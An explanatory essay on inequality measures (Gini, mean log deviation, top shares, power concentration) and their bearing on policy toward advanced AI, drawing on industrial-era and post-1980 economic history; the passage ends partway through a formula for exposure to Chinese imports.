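# Which inequality measure should guide policy toward advanced AI

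## The four measures and how they are calculated

Economic inequality is the uneven distribution of income or wealth among people or countries. Economists measure it in several ways, and one measure can fall while another rises over the same period. The choice of measure therefore matters for policy toward advanced artificial intelligence (AI). If AI helps poor countries grow faster but most of the gains within each country go to the owners of capital, incomes become more equal between countries and less equal within them. A government that has promised to keep AI from widening inequality then has to decide which of these changes counts.

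Four measures cover most of the debate. Between-country inequality is the difference in average income between countries. Within-country inequality is the difference in income or wealth among people living in the same country. Global individual inequality covers everyone in the world, each at their own income. Power concentration is the degree to which a few actors can get the outcomes they favour over the resistance of others. Global individual inequality is the sum of a between-country part and a within-country part, and power concentration is not included in that sum.

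### Countries, populations and individuals

In *Globalization and Inequality*, the economist Branko Milanovic distinguishes three concepts of inequality across borders, which differ in whom they count and what income they assign to each.

Concept 1 compares the average incomes of countries and gives each country the same weight, so Luxembourg counts as much as China. Milanovic likens it to the United Nations General Assembly, where each state has one ambassador. The calculation requires only each country's income per head, from the national accounts.

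Concept 2 compares the same national averages but weights each country by its population. Milanovic pictures everyone alive as an ambassador who carries their own country's average. The only extra data needed are population figures. Anand and Segal (2006), in *What do we know about global income inequality?*, call Concept 2 between-country inequality, which is the usual sense of the term.

Concept 3 measures global individual inequality by using each person's actual income instead of national averages, as if the world were one country. This requires much more data, because national accounts do not record how income is divided among households. Household surveys do, and Milanovic, in *Global Income Inequality in Numbers*, estimates that it takes perhaps 120 to 130 of them to cover more than 90% of the world's population. The first available Chinese surveys date from the early 1980s and the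 first usable Soviet ones from 1988, so figures for earlier years are approximations. The countries missing from his data, including Afghanistan, Sudan and Somalia, are all poor, so his estimates of global inequality are too low.

Concept 2 inequality cannot be higher than Concept 3 inequality, because it replaces people's incomes with national averages and so leaves out differences within countries. Milanovic shows the link by splitting countries into provinces, then into smaller and smaller units. If each person were a country, the two concepts would be the same.

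In the last two decades of the twentieth century, Concept 1 inequality rose while Concept 2 inequality fell, because China and India grew fast while many smaller poor countries fell behind. Critics of globalisation tended to cite Concept 1, while its defenders tended to cite Concept 2. Concept 1 suits questions that treat states as units, such as whether poor economies tend to catch up with rich ones. It is a bad guide to how people fare, since it gives one resident of Luxembourg about two thousand times the weight of one resident of China.

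### From a list of incomes to one number

Once a researcher has settled whose incomes to count, a formula has to reduce the list to a single figure. The best known is the Gini coefficient. Shifa and Ranchhod (2026), in *Handbook on Inequality Measurement for Country Studies*, write it as

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ| / (2N²μ)

where yᵢ and yⱼ are the incomes of persons i and j, N is the number of people and μ is their mean income. In words, take the gap between every pair of people, average the gaps, and divide by twice the mean. The result is 0 if all incomes are equal and approaches 1 if one person has everything, and economists often quote it as 0 to 100 points. Multiplying the Gini by twice the mean gives back the expected income gap between two people drawn at random. A Gini of about 70 points, which Milanovic found for the whole world in 2008, corresponds to a world in which the richest 8% receive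 half of all income and the other 92% share the rest.

A top share is the fraction of all income or wealth that a group at the top holds, such as the richest 1% or 10%. In a teaching exercise with South African survey data for 2008, Shifa and Ranchhod find that the richest tenth received 57% of income and the poorest tenth less than 1%. Top shares have the weakness of not reflecting how income or wealth is distributed below the cut-off. Money can pass from the upper middle class to the poorest without changing the share of the top 1%.

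The mean log deviation, or MLD, is the average of the logarithm of mean income divided by each person's income:

MLD = (1/N) Σᵢ ln(μ / yᵢ)

A person on the mean income adds nothing to the sum, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. Someone on half the mean adds 0.69, and someone on a tenth of the mean adds 2.30. People above the mean subtract from the sum, but never enough to make the average negative. The index has no upper limit, and it is most sensitive to changes in the incomes of the poor.

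The great advantage of the MLD is that it splits exactly. Suppose person i lives in country k, where the mean income is μₖ. The ratio μ/yᵢ equals μ/μₖ multiplied by μₖ/yᵢ, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Averaging over everyone in the world then gives

MLD = Σₖ pₖ ln(μ / μₖ) + Σₖ pₖ MLDₖ

where pₖ is country k's share of world population and MLDₖ is the mean log deviation among its own residents. The left-hand sum is the between-country part, the inequality that would remain if everyone received their national average. This is Concept 2 again. The right-hand sum is the within-country part, an average of national inequalities in which each country counts by its population. The World Bank text *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* notes how much this plain weighting simplifies interpretation.

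The Gini does not generally split this way. Martin Ravallion (2018) points out in *What might explain today's conflicting narratives on global inequality?* that the Gini's parts add up exactly only when the groups' income ranges do not overlap, and national income ranges overlap a great deal. In Milanovic's data for 1998, the richest Brazilians were as well off as rich Western Europeans, while the poorest Brazilians were poorer than almost everyone else in the world.

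The Theil T, a related index, splits exactly into between-country and within-country parts, but it weights countries by their share of world income. Equalising average incomes across countries would change those weights, and so change the within-country part too. The MLD weights countries by population, which does not change when income is redistributed, so Lakner and Milanovic (2016) use it for their decomposition. Their results therefore mean that equalising average incomes between countries in 2008, with relative inequality inside each country unchanged, would have removed about 77% of global inequality. Equalising incomes inside every country, with national averages unchanged, would have removed only 23%.

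The choice of index can determine whether measured inequality rises or falls. In Lakner and Milanovic's data, the global MLD fell by 10% and the global Gini by about 2% between 1988 and 2008, while an index from the same family as the MLD, but most sensitive to very high incomes, rose by 16%. Over those years, average incomes grew by about 71% around the middle of the world distribution, by less than 5% between the 80th and 90th percentiles, and by 65% for the top 1%. The middle gained on the groups above it while the very top pulled away from them, and each index weights these two changes differently.

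The MLD is undefined if anyone has an income of zero, because zero has no logarithm. Standard software therefore drops people with no income, or the researcher replaces the zero with a small number such as 1. If automation left some people with no income, the MLD would either omit them or depend heavily on the number that replaces zero.

### A four-person world

A small example shows how the measures can give different results. Countries R and P each have two residents, who earn 30 and 50 in R and 4 and 6 in P. After a new technology arrives, the poorer resident of R still earns 30 and the richer one earns 70. In P, incomes rise to 6 and 14.

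Before the shock the world mean is 22.5, and the national means are 40 and 5. Each country holds half the population, so the between-country part is half of ln(22.5/40) plus half of ln(22.5/5), which is 0.464. The mean log deviation is 0.032 inside R and 0.020 inside P, so the within-country part is their average, 0.026. The total is 0.491, which differs slightly from the sum of the two parts because they are rounded. After the shock the world mean is 30 and the national means are 50 and 10. The between-country part falls to 0.294. The mean log deviation inside each country rises to 0.087, which is therefore also the within-country part, and the total is 0.381.

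| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Between-country part of the MLD | 0.464 | 0.294 |
| Within-country part of the MLD | 0.026 | 0.087 |
| Total MLD (global individual inequality) | 0.491 | 0.381 |
| Gini coefficient of the four incomes | 0.450 | 0.433 |
| Richest person's share of all income | 56% | 58% |
| Gap between richest and poorest | 46 | 64 |

An aid agency concerned with the gap between countries would welcome this technology, because the ratio of average income in R to that in P has fallen from eight to five. The government of R has less reason to welcome it. Its poorer citizen has gained nothing while national income per head has grown by a quarter, so that citizen's share of national income has fallen from 37.5% to 30%. Across all four people, the MLD and the Gini both fall, because P's residents were so poor that their gains outweigh the rise in inequality within each country.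 The top share still rises, since it depends only on the richest person's income and the total.

The between-country share of inequality in this world also falls, from about 95% before the shock to 77% after it, which happens to be the share that Lakner and Milanovic found for the real world in 2008. As average incomes converge, there is less between-country inequality left to reduce, and inequality within countries makes up more of the total.

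### Relative and absolute inequality

The Gini, top shares and the MLD measure relative inequality, while the last row of the table measures absolute inequality. Relative inequality depends on the ratios between incomes, so doubling everyone's income leaves it unchanged. Absolute inequality depends on the differences between incomes, so it doubles when all incomes double and stays the same when everyone receives the same additional sum.

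In the four-person world, even inequality between countries rose in absolute terms. The ratio of the national averages fell from 8 to 5, but the difference between them grew from 35 to 40. Total income rose by 30, of which the richest person received 20. The richer resident of P had the fastest proportional growth, 133%, but gained only 8.

The absolute Gini is the ordinary Gini multiplied by mean income. In the example, it rises from 10.1 to 13.0 while the ordinary Gini falls. Milanovic (2024), in *The three eras of global inequality, 1820–2020*, finds that between 1988 and 2018 the global Gini fell from 69 to 60 points while the absolute Gini rose by 47%.

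Researchers disagree about whether to use relative or absolute measures. Shifa and Ranchhod prefer relative measures because they do not depend on the units of income, whereas the variance, a simple absolute measure, changes if the same incomes are in cents instead of dollars. This objection is much weaker when all incomes are in dollars of constant purchasing power. Milanovic makes the stronger objection that income growth obscures changes in distribution when inequality is measured absolutely. The Gini of the United States fell from 0.51 in 1860, when 13% of the population was enslaved, to 0.41 in 2018. The absolute Gini rose about tenfold over the same period, almost entirely because average income rose twelvefold, but few people would conclude that the slave economy was more equal.

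Ravallion answers that the public does not share economists' preference for ratios, and that there is little doubt global inequality has been rising in absolute terms. His earlier paper, *Competing concepts of inequality in the globalization debate*, traced much of the dispute over globalisation to such value judgments, which the opposing sides had built into their statistics without saying so.

The dispute matters more the faster incomes grow. If AI raised average income severalfold, absolute gaps would almost certainly widen, even under policies that favoured the poor in proportional terms. A rule against any increase in absolute inequality would then come close to prohibiting growth. Absolute figures are still useful for the narrower question of who receives the new money, as Milanovic also grants.

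### Exchange rates

There are two ways to convert incomes into a common currency to compare them across countries. Market exchange rates are the rates at which currencies trade. Purchasing power parity, or PPP, adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. In 2018 the price level in Switzerland was 1.32 times the American level and in India 0.29 times, so an Indian income buys far more at home than its dollar value at market exchange rates suggests.

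In the four-person world, suppose the incomes above are in PPP terms and prices in P are half those in R. At market rates, P's residents then earn 2 and 3 instead of 4 and 6. The between-country part of the MLD before the shock rises from 0.464 to 0.754. The within-country part stays at 0.026, because halving every income in P leaves the ratios inside P unchanged. The choice between PPP and market rates therefore affects between-country and global individual inequality, but not relative inequality inside a country with one price level.

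Milanovic finds global inequality about 10 Gini points higher at market exchange rates than at PPP. In 2018 the Gini was 72 at market rates and 60 at PPP. The two series mostly fall together, but they diverged in the 1990s, when steep devaluations in Africa, Latin America and Eastern Europe cut incomes there much more in dollars than in local buying power. Population-weighted inequality between countries rose at market rates that decade while it fell at PPP.

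Anand and Segal choose the exchange rate according to the question. PPP is the natural choice for comparing living standards. Unlike the economist Robert Wade, they also prefer it for predicting migration, because people move to live better. Market rates are suited to measuring a country's economic and geopolitical weight. Milanovic adds that incomes at market rates compare people's ability to buy goods with international prices. Advanced chips have international prices, so a poor country's access to compute (the hardware and capacity used to train and run AI models) depends on its income at market rates.

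### Income, consumption or wealth

The choice of data is as open to disagreement as the choice of currency. Income per head in the national accounts includes items that no household receives, such as retained company profits and defence spending. Milanovic (2006), in *Global Income Inequality*, puts household disposable income in Western Europe at about 60% of the national total. If AI companies retain their profits, those profits raise their home country's income per head but do not appear in household surveys. A between-country figure based on national accounts would then include money that a within-country figure based on surveys leaves out.

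Surveys also differ in whether they record income or consumption. Those in rich countries and Latin America mostly record income, while those in most developing countries record consumption, which is easier to measure where people farm for themselves or work informally. Consumption is usually distributed more equally than income because rich households save a larger share of what they earn. Global estimates have to combine both kinds of survey. Milanovic's figures for 1998 use 63 consumption surveys and 59 income surveys, and he concedes that nobody can estimate the size or direction of the resulting error.

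Surveys are least reliable for the rich, who are less likely to answer them and tend to understate what they own. French surveys miss about 40% of income from capital, by one estimate that Milanovic cites, and an older Japanese study found that surveys captured only 12% of property income. Lakner and Milanovic tried to correct for this by taking the amount by which consumption in each country's national accounts exceeded the survey average and assigning all of it to the richest tenth. The correction added 4 to 6 points to the global Gini and erased almost all of its decline between 1988 and 2008. Milanovic's later adjustment adds only about 2 points and hardly changes the trend. Both corrections depend on assumptions about who holds the missing money, so the level of global inequality is uncertain by several points, and the size of its decline before 2008 is less certain than the published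 series suggest. If AI moves income from wages to capital, more of the world's income will be in the form that surveys record least well.

Wealth is the value of what people own minus what they owe. Most household surveys leave out capital gains, so a shareholder whose stake in an AI company doubles in value may report no extra income if they sell none of it, whereas a measure of wealth would include the gain at once. But many households have zero or negative wealth, for which the MLD can't be calculated, so top shares are a more practical summary.

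### Why power needs its own measure

Income figures are only a rough proxy for power. Anand and Segal propose a "concept zero", which compares countries by total national income at market exchange rates rather than income per head. Total income helps explain China's weight in world politics and the importance of India and Brazil in trade negotiations, even though people in these countries are on average much poorer than Norwegians. But concept zero treats each state as a single actor, so it does not measure the power of a firm that controls a technology several states depend on, or of a faction that has captured a state.

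The standard inequality measures are unsuitable for measuring power for a more basic reason. Shifa and Ranchhod list anonymity among the properties an inequality measure should have, meaning that swapping incomes between people leaves the result unchanged. This makes sense for incomes, but power depends on the position a person holds. Suppose that after the shock the richest resident of R could also decide whether P may go on using the new technology. Every figure in the table would stay the same, even though that person could now take away the gains of P's residents. Someone can also have great power without a high income, such as an official on a modest salary who commands an army. A measure of power has to start from control over decisions, such as votes, ownership of essential systems or command of force.

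## Industrialisation and early world trade, 1820 to 1950

Between 1820 and 1950, factories, steam power and cheap ocean freight raised average incomes in some countries far above those in the rest of the world. Between-country inequality rose steeply, while within-country inequality rose slightly and then fell. Global individual inequality increased. Political power spread to more citizens in many industrial countries, and a few of those countries came to rule much of Asia and Africa.

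### The rise in global inequality

Milanovic puts the global Gini at 49 points in 1820, 62 in 1910 and 66 in 1950. He also estimates the mean log deviation (MLD), which separates changes in inequality between countries from changes within them.

| | 1820 | 1870 | 1910 | 1929 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Gini (points) | 49 | 56 | 62 | 62 | 66 |
| Global MLD | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
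| Between-country part | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Within-country part | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Between-country share | 17% | 33% | 47% | 51% | 68% |

In 1820 average incomes differed little between countries, and most global inequality was within them. The global MLD rose by 0.30 between 1820 and 1910, and differences between countries accounted for 0.27 of that rise. From 1910 to 1950 the between-country part rose by another 0.26, while the within-country part fell by 0.10. Much of this later between-country rise came with the Second World War, which raised incomes in the United States and further impoverished China and India.

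In the World Inequality Report's *Global Economic Inequality* (2026), the income share of the world's richest 1% peaked around 1910 and then fell until the 1970s, although Milanovic's Gini was higher in 1950 than in 1910. The poorest half of the world did not benefit from this decline, and its share of income fell from 14% in 1820 to 6% in 1980.

The nineteenth-century figures are rough. Milanovic starts from a dataset by the economists François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson, who divided the world into 33 countries or blocs and gave every country in a bloc the same income distribution. One bloc covers 47 African countries, another covers 46 Asian countries, and a third covers 37 Latin American and Caribbean countries. Average incomes are available for only 47 countries in 1820 and 32 in 1850. Milanovic says that some of the distributions within countries may be little more than guesses.

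He also calculates the within-country part by subtracting a between-country figure based on every available country from a global figure based on the 33 blocs. Calculating both from the blocs gives a within-country part of 0.37 in 1820, 0.40 in 1910 and 0.30 in 1950, so this mismatch does not create the pattern. The steep rise in inequality between countries is the most reliable finding, because it is very large and requires only data on average incomes. The small rise within countries before 1910 is well inside any reasonable margin of error, though separate studies of Britain, France, Germany and the United States also point to growing inequality in those countries.

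The growth of world trade over the same period does not prove that trade caused the divergence in incomes. Lindert and Williamson (2001), in *Does Globalization Make the World More Unequal?*, point out that income gaps had been widening since 1600 or earlier, whereas prices on different continents began to converge only in the 1820s. They attribute the divergence mainly to differences in schooling, property rights and the quality of government, and argue that trade and migration narrowed the gaps among the countries that took part. The cotton trade is a hard case for their view because it followed a new technology and a poor country lost its main export industry.

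### British machines and Indian cloth

In the early eighteenth century India was the world's leading producer of cotton textiles. In a working paper, *Cotton Textiles And The Great Divergence*, and a later article, *Lancashire, India, and shifting competitive advantage in cotton textiles, 1700-1850* (2009), Stephen Broadberry and Bishnupriya Gupta explain the loss of that position in terms of unit labour cost, which is the wage divided by output per worker. Around 1770 a cotton worker in Lancashire, the centre of the British industry, earned about 9 shillings a week, and an Indian worker earned about 1 shilling and 6 pence. The British wage was six times the Indian wage, but output per worker was only about 2.5 times as high, so the labour cost of British cloth was about 2.4 times that of Indian cloth.

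High wages gave British producers a reason to look for labour-saving machines. In 1780, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into fine yarn took about 2,000 hours of work on Samuel Crompton's spinning mule. The power-assisted mule cut this to 300 hours by 1795, and the automatic mule to 135 by 1825. Indian hand spinners needed an estimated 50,000 hours, though this figure is rough. By 1820, on Broadberry and Gupta's figures, British output per worker was about 16 times the Indian level and wages were about five times as high, so British unit labour costs had fallen to a third of India's.

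These productivity figures depend on strong assumptions. The estimate for 1770 is based on the number of men at each loom, usually one in Lancashire and two or three in India, and assumes that the looms produced the same amount of cloth. The estimate for 1820 is based on the fall in British export prices and assumes that Indian productivity did not change. But costs moved so far that the errors would have to be very large to reverse the result.

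British goods displaced Indian ones first in Britain, then in markets such as West Africa, and last in India itself, where transport costs protected local weavers. Indian exports to Britain fell from about 2.2 million pieces of cloth a year in the 1790s to 271,000 in the 1830s. Total exports fell more slowly, from 4.5 million pieces to 3 million, and were still about 2.3 million in the 1850s. British cotton goods supplied about 4% of the Indian market in the early 1830s, 35% in the late 1850s and 58% in 1880–81.

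Employment is harder to trace than trade. The market shares come from Thomas Ellison, a Victorian writer on the cotton trade, who assumed that each Indian used 2.5 pounds of cotton a year. On that assumption, Indian producers' home sales fell from about 360 million pounds in the early 1830s to 250 million in 1880–81. A survey of Bengal published in 1833 put a full-time spinner's output at about 2.5 pounds a month, so the lost sales equal the work of roughly 3.7 million full-time spinners. Most women spun part-time, so many more households would have lost some income. The figure is too high if Indians bought more cloth as it became cheaper, and too low to the extent that Indian factories, which opened from the 1850s, replaced hand spinning.

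The decline may have had causes other than machines. Clingingsmith and Williamson (2008), in *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India*, date the greatest losses to between about 1750 and 1860, and weigh world prices against the break-up of the Mughal Empire and more frequent drought. The dates give some support to these local causes. British unit labour costs were still more than twice India's in 1770, so competition from Lancashire cannot explain losses in the first decades of that period. It is a much better explanation for losses after 1800.

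British trade policy is another possible cause. Parliament banned imports of printed Indian calico in 1701, extended the ban to plain calico in 1721 and repealed it in 1774. The economic historian Patrick O'Brien and colleagues argue that this protection helped the British industry to grow. Broadberry and Gupta think its effect was neutral, because merchants evaded the ban and Indian exports continued to rise. The timing supports their view, since sales to Britain collapsed only after the 1790s. But they also suspect that the East India Company, which came to govern much of India, had enough buying power in some regions to hold down the prices it paid weavers.

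Indian buyers gained from cheaper cloth, and India's raw material exports became more valuable. But specialising in raw materials risked drawing labour and capital away from industry and slowing later growth. Lindert and Williamson cite a study of 19 countries between 1870 and 1940 in which better export prices raised growth in industrial countries and lowered it in countries that exported raw materials. The effect was seldom more than a tenth of the growth rate, so it explains only a small part of the divergence in those years. Because the study starts in 1870, it provides little evidence about India's earlier losses.

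### Engels' pause and the dispute over it

British workers were also slow to gain from the new machines. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

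Allen explains both phases with a growth model in which savings come from property owners. New technology increased the demand for capital and raised the rate of profit from near 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% to about half. Owners invested part of their profits in more machinery, and once the stock of capital had grown enough to meet the demand, wages rose in line with productivity. On this account, the profits that increased inequality also funded the investment that eventually stopped its rise, so a tax on profits could have helped workers at first but slowed their later gains.

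Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the fall in labour's share. Labour's share is the real wage divided by output per worker:

Labour's share = (w/p) / (Y/L)

where w is the money wage, p the price level, Y real output and L the number of workers. The result depends on which prices p includes. Suppose a spinner's pay and the price of bread stay the same while the price of yarn halves. The spinner can buy no more bread, but the pay now costs the mill owner twice as much yarn. Living standards depend on the first comparison and labour's share on the second. Allen adjusted wages for the cost of living, whereas Crafts adjusts them for the prices of everything that Britain produced, including exports such as cotton cloth that were becoming much cheaper.

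With this change and newer output data, Crafts finds that labour's share rose from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 44%. Crafts still finds that the share of profits rose, from 17% in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but mainly at the expense of landowners.

Allen's paper contains a partial answer to this criticism. He also calculated labour's share in current prices, which requires no price adjustment, and found a fall from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But he used an older national income series for that calculation, and Crafts notes that Allen's estimates conflict with the others he compares. The evidence that workers' living standards lagged is better than the evidence that labour's share fell steeply, but even the lag depends on which wage series is right. Output per worker rose by about 38% between 1780 and 1840 on the newer data. Real earnings rose by 18% on Allen's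 cost-of-living index, but Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate 35% and Gregory Clark 46.5%.

Economists such as Carl Benedikt Frey, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have used the episode as a warning about AI. Crafts thinks it is a poor precedent, because output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year in the six decades after 1770. Britain's population was also growing by more than 1% a year by then, which in earlier centuries would have cut wages sharply. The period therefore offers little guidance on how a fast labour-saving technology would affect wages.

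### Cheap grain and the Atlantic economy

Food prices partly explain why British living standards lagged. Until their repeal in 1846, the Corn Laws restricted grain imports, which kept bread expensive and protected landowners. Lindert and Williamson judge that repeal benefited British workers and the rest of the world but clearly hurt British landlords, then the richest group in the world.

The larger change came after 1870, when railways and steamships brought North American grain to Europe. *Globalization and Inequality: Historical Trends* (O'Rourke, 2001) reports that wheat cost 58% more in Liverpool than in Chicago in 1870 but only 16% more in 1913. As grain prices fell in Europe relative to the American Midwest, farmland values followed. Between 1870 and 1910, real land prices rose by more than 250% in the United States and more than 400% in Australia, but fell by more than half in Britain.

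Trade theory predicts this pattern. Countries export goods that make heavy use of their plentiful resources, which raises the return to those resources, and import goods that make heavy use of their scarce ones, which lowers the return to them. Europe had many workers and little land, so trade raised wages relative to rents. In North America, Australia and Argentina, where land was plentiful, trade raised rents relative to wages. Landowners were usually near the top of the income distribution and unskilled workers near the bottom, so inequality tended to fall in Europe and rise in the land-rich countries.

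Between 1870 and 1910 the ratio of wages to land rents or prices rose 2.7-fold in Britain and 5.6-fold in Ireland. It rose less in France and Germany, which put tariffs on grain. It fell by half in the United States and by three-quarters in Australia. Few incomes were recorded directly, so Jeffrey Williamson, whose results O'Rourke summarises, used the ratio of unskilled wages to output per hour worked. With 1870 set at 100, this ratio had risen to a little over 150 in Denmark and Sweden by 1913, which indicates falling inequality. It had fallen to between 53 and 58 in Australia and the United States.

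Migration also narrowed wage gaps between countries. About 60 million Europeans moved overseas between 1820 and 1914, most of them young and unskilled. Lindert and Williamson report that by 1910 emigration had reduced Ireland's labour force by 45% and raised Irish wages by 32%, while immigration had increased Argentina's labour force by 86% and lowered wages there by 22%. Across 17 Atlantic countries, differences in real wages narrowed by 28% between 1870 and 1910, but would have widened by 7% without migration. These estimates overstate the effect somewhat, because investors also moved capital to the countries that received migrants, which supported wages there. After allowing for this, migration explains about 70% of the wage convergence.

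National averages leave out much of what migrants gained. An Irish labourer who moved to Boston might double his wage, reducing global individual inequality, but his arrival as another poor resident increased measured inequality within the United States. The three income measures can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same policy of open borders, even though the migrant is much better off.

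Williamson (1996), in *Globalization and Inequality Past and Present*, attributes more than a third of the rise in inequality in the land-rich countries, and more than half of the fall in Europe, to technological change rather than to trade or migration. The theory fails in Japan and Taiwan, where land was scarce and wages were rising relative to rents, but unskilled wages fell relative to output per worker.

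Atlantic convergence also did little to narrow gaps worldwide, because there was no migration from the poorest countries to the richest comparable to the mass migration from Europe, and capital went mostly to places that already had high incomes and plentiful land. Openness narrowed gaps between countries within the Atlantic economy, but the people who lost from it resisted. Continental European governments raised grain tariffs from the late 1870s, and countries that received migrants began to restrict entry. Williamson concludes that the inequality trends before 1914 were partly responsible for the interwar retreat from open trade and migration.

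### Votes at home and empire abroad

Political power became less concentrated within many industrial countries during this period. In Britain, Parliament widened the right to vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, after which about 60% of men could vote. In 1918 it gave the vote to almost all men and to most women over 30, and in 1928 to women on the same terms as men. France gave the vote to all men in 1848 and to women in 1944. But southern American states stopped most Black citizens from voting until the 1960s.

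Power among countries became more concentrated. European states conquered most of Africa and ruled India, and Japan took Korea and Taiwan. Countries differed, for example, in their control over tariffs. Germany and France could protect their farmers against foreign grain. According to Lindert and Williamson, an 1842 treaty required China to keep its tariffs at or below 5%, and Siam accepted a limit of 3% in 1855. India and Indonesia followed the trade policies of Britain and the Netherlands, whose governments they did not elect.

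Japan shows especially clearly that a country's income can rise even when its government lacks the power to choose its trade policy freely. American warships pressed it to open its ports in 1858, and its foreign trade grew 70-fold over the next 15 years. By one estimate, the prices of its exports rose 3.5-fold relative to those of its imports, which made the country richer.

Historians disagree about how much of the income gap empire caused. Milanovic argues that military superiority and colonisation reinforced a gap that industrialisation had opened. Lindert and Williamson cite quantitative studies that found that, Spain aside, the countries that pulled ahead between 1500 and 1820 did not do so through gains from overseas trade and empire. Those studies end before the main period of industrial empire, so they do not settle the question for the nineteenth century.

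Incomes within a country can also become more equal while power becomes more concentrated. Milanovic finds that income inequality fell in Russia and China after communist revolutions put a single party in control of the state. India, by contrast, became independent in 1947 and gave every adult the vote in its 1950 constitution, when inequality between countries was more than eight times its 1820 level.

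## China's rise, import competition and automation since 1980

The income gap that industrialisation had opened between countries stayed very wide until the end of the twentieth century, then narrowed quickly as incomes in China, and later in India and other parts of Asia, grew much faster than in rich countries. Over the same decades, inequality rose within the United States, China, India, Russia and much of Europe, but global inequality between individuals fell because the narrowing between countries was larger. More people gained political power through democratic rights until the early 2000s, but governments in several of the most populous countries then took many of those rights away.

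### The fall in global inequality

Milanovic estimates that the global Gini stayed between 67 and 70 points throughout the second half of the twentieth century, then fell to 60 by 2018. Average income and the absolute Gini, both in PPP dollars at 2011 prices, rose over the same period.

| | 1988 | 1993 | 1998 | 2003 | 2008 | 2013 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Gini (points) | 69 | 69 | 68 | 69 | 66 | 62 | 60 |
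| Average income | 4,029 | 4,047 | 4,288 | 4,532 | 5,219 | 5,836 | 6,843 |
| Absolute Gini | 2,796 | 2,796 | 2,933 | 3,114 | 3,497 | 3,600 | 4,114 |

Almost all of the decline came after 2003. Countries' average incomes began to converge in the 1990s, but rising inequality within countries roughly offset this. The later fall was fast by historical standards. The Gini dropped 9 points in 15 years, whereas its rise from about 50 points in 1820 to 62 just before the First World War took about 90 years.

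Other researchers also find that inequality fell, but they differ on how much. Among the studies that Milanovic compares, Lucas Chancel and Thomas Piketty find a fall of 5 points for incomes before tax, while Zsolt Darvas finds a fall of 10 points by 2015.

China accounts for much of the fall in global inequality because it had between a fifth and a quarter of the world's people and started out very poor. By 2018 its average household income was about 7,000 PPP dollars, close to the world average of 7,600, so further Chinese growth will soon stop reducing global inequality and may begin to increase it. The gap between rich countries and poor countries other than China remains large. In 2018 the median income in the rich group was more than eight times the median in the poor group, and more than 22 times at market exchange rates.

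The expected income gap between two people drawn at random, which is twice the absolute Gini, rose from about $5,600 in 1988 to about $8,200 in 2018. Growth rates alone don't show this increase. Between the financial crisis and 2018, Chinese incomes grew by more than 8% a year at almost every level of the distribution, while American and German incomes grew by about 2%. Yet China's faster growth had only just begun to produce gains of similar size in dollars. The median Chinese person gained just over $3,000, compared with $2,700 for the median American and nearly $4,000 for the median German.

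Latin America was the main exception to rising inequality within countries. Inequality there started very high and fell slightly or stayed about the same.

### The elephant curve

Lakner and Milanovic made the best-known graph of who gained from this period. They ranked everyone in the world by income in 1988 and again in 2008, and calculated how much income had grown at each percentile. Income grew fast in the middle, barely grew between the 80th and 90th percentiles, and rose steeply for the richest 1%, so the line on the graph resembles an elephant with a raised trunk.

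Many readers took the graph as a summary of globalisation, in which Asian workers around the middle had gained, the rich world's lower middle class had stagnated, and the global elite had done very well. Milanovic points out that it fits two explanations. Firms may have moved production abroad, which would explain why the Asian middle gained while the rich world's lower middle class stagnated. The gap between that class and the richest may have domestic causes, such as lower taxes on high incomes or technology that favoured skilled workers.

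Adam Corlett's *Examining an Elephant* (2016), published by the British think tank the Resolution Foundation, challenged the interpretation of the graph, though not its arithmetic. The 1988 and 2008 data cover different sets of countries, and population grew faster in poor countries than in rich ones, which changes the graph even if nobody's income changes. Suppose a poor country's population doubles and everyone's income stays the same. Everyone above the additional poor people moves up the ranking, so the 80th percentile falls on a lower income, and the graph shows a loss there that no individual has suffered. Corlett also found that weak growth in Japan and the collapse of incomes in the former Soviet bloc explained much of the stagnation, and that the lower middle classes of other rich countries had very different experiences.

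Lakner and Milanovic had anticipated part of this criticism. They also calculated growth while keeping groups, such as the third-poorest tenth of Germans, in their 1988 positions. The groups between the 81st and 90th global percentiles in 1988 still had very slow growth. They contained about 420 million people, about 365 million of them in the rich economies, mostly in the lower halves of their national distributions. This addresses the objection that the percentiles contained different people in each year, but not Corlett's point about Japan, because the rich economies in the calculation include Japan.

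The elephant curve describes two particular decades, and the pattern did not last. Between 2008 and 2018, incomes grew fastest among the poorest fifth of the world, at about 7% a year, while those of the global top 1% grew by only 1.3% a year. The financial crisis had hit the rich in rich countries, who make up more than four-fifths of the top 1%.

Some of the later income growth in the world's poorest fifth also came from changes in who belonged to it. The number of rural Chinese in the group fell from about 200 million to 75 million, and people from Bangladesh, Pakistan and Nigeria, whose incomes had grown more slowly, took their places. The newcomers were better off than the people they replaced, so the group's average income rose without necessarily making anyone in it richer.

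The same reshuffling affected people in rich countries. Between 1988 and 2018, urban Chinese groups rose by 24 to 29 percentiles in the world ranking, while the poorest tenth of Italians fell by 20 percentiles and the poorest tenth of Americans by 7. People can fall in the ranking without losing income, so these falls do not show whether Chinese growth harmed them. To find out, economists compared places within the same country that faced different amounts of Chinese competition.

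### American areas that competed with China

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 3.1% in 1991 to 17.6% in 2015 (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021, *On the Persistence of the China Shock*). Market reforms, foreign technology and migration from the countryside raised output per worker in Chinese factories by about 8% a year between 1998 and 2007. These changes made China richer and put its factories in competition with American ones.

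Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are areas within which most people both live and work. They measured each area's exposure to Chinese imports as

Exposureᵢ = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ / Lⱼ) × (ΔMⱼ / Lᵢ)

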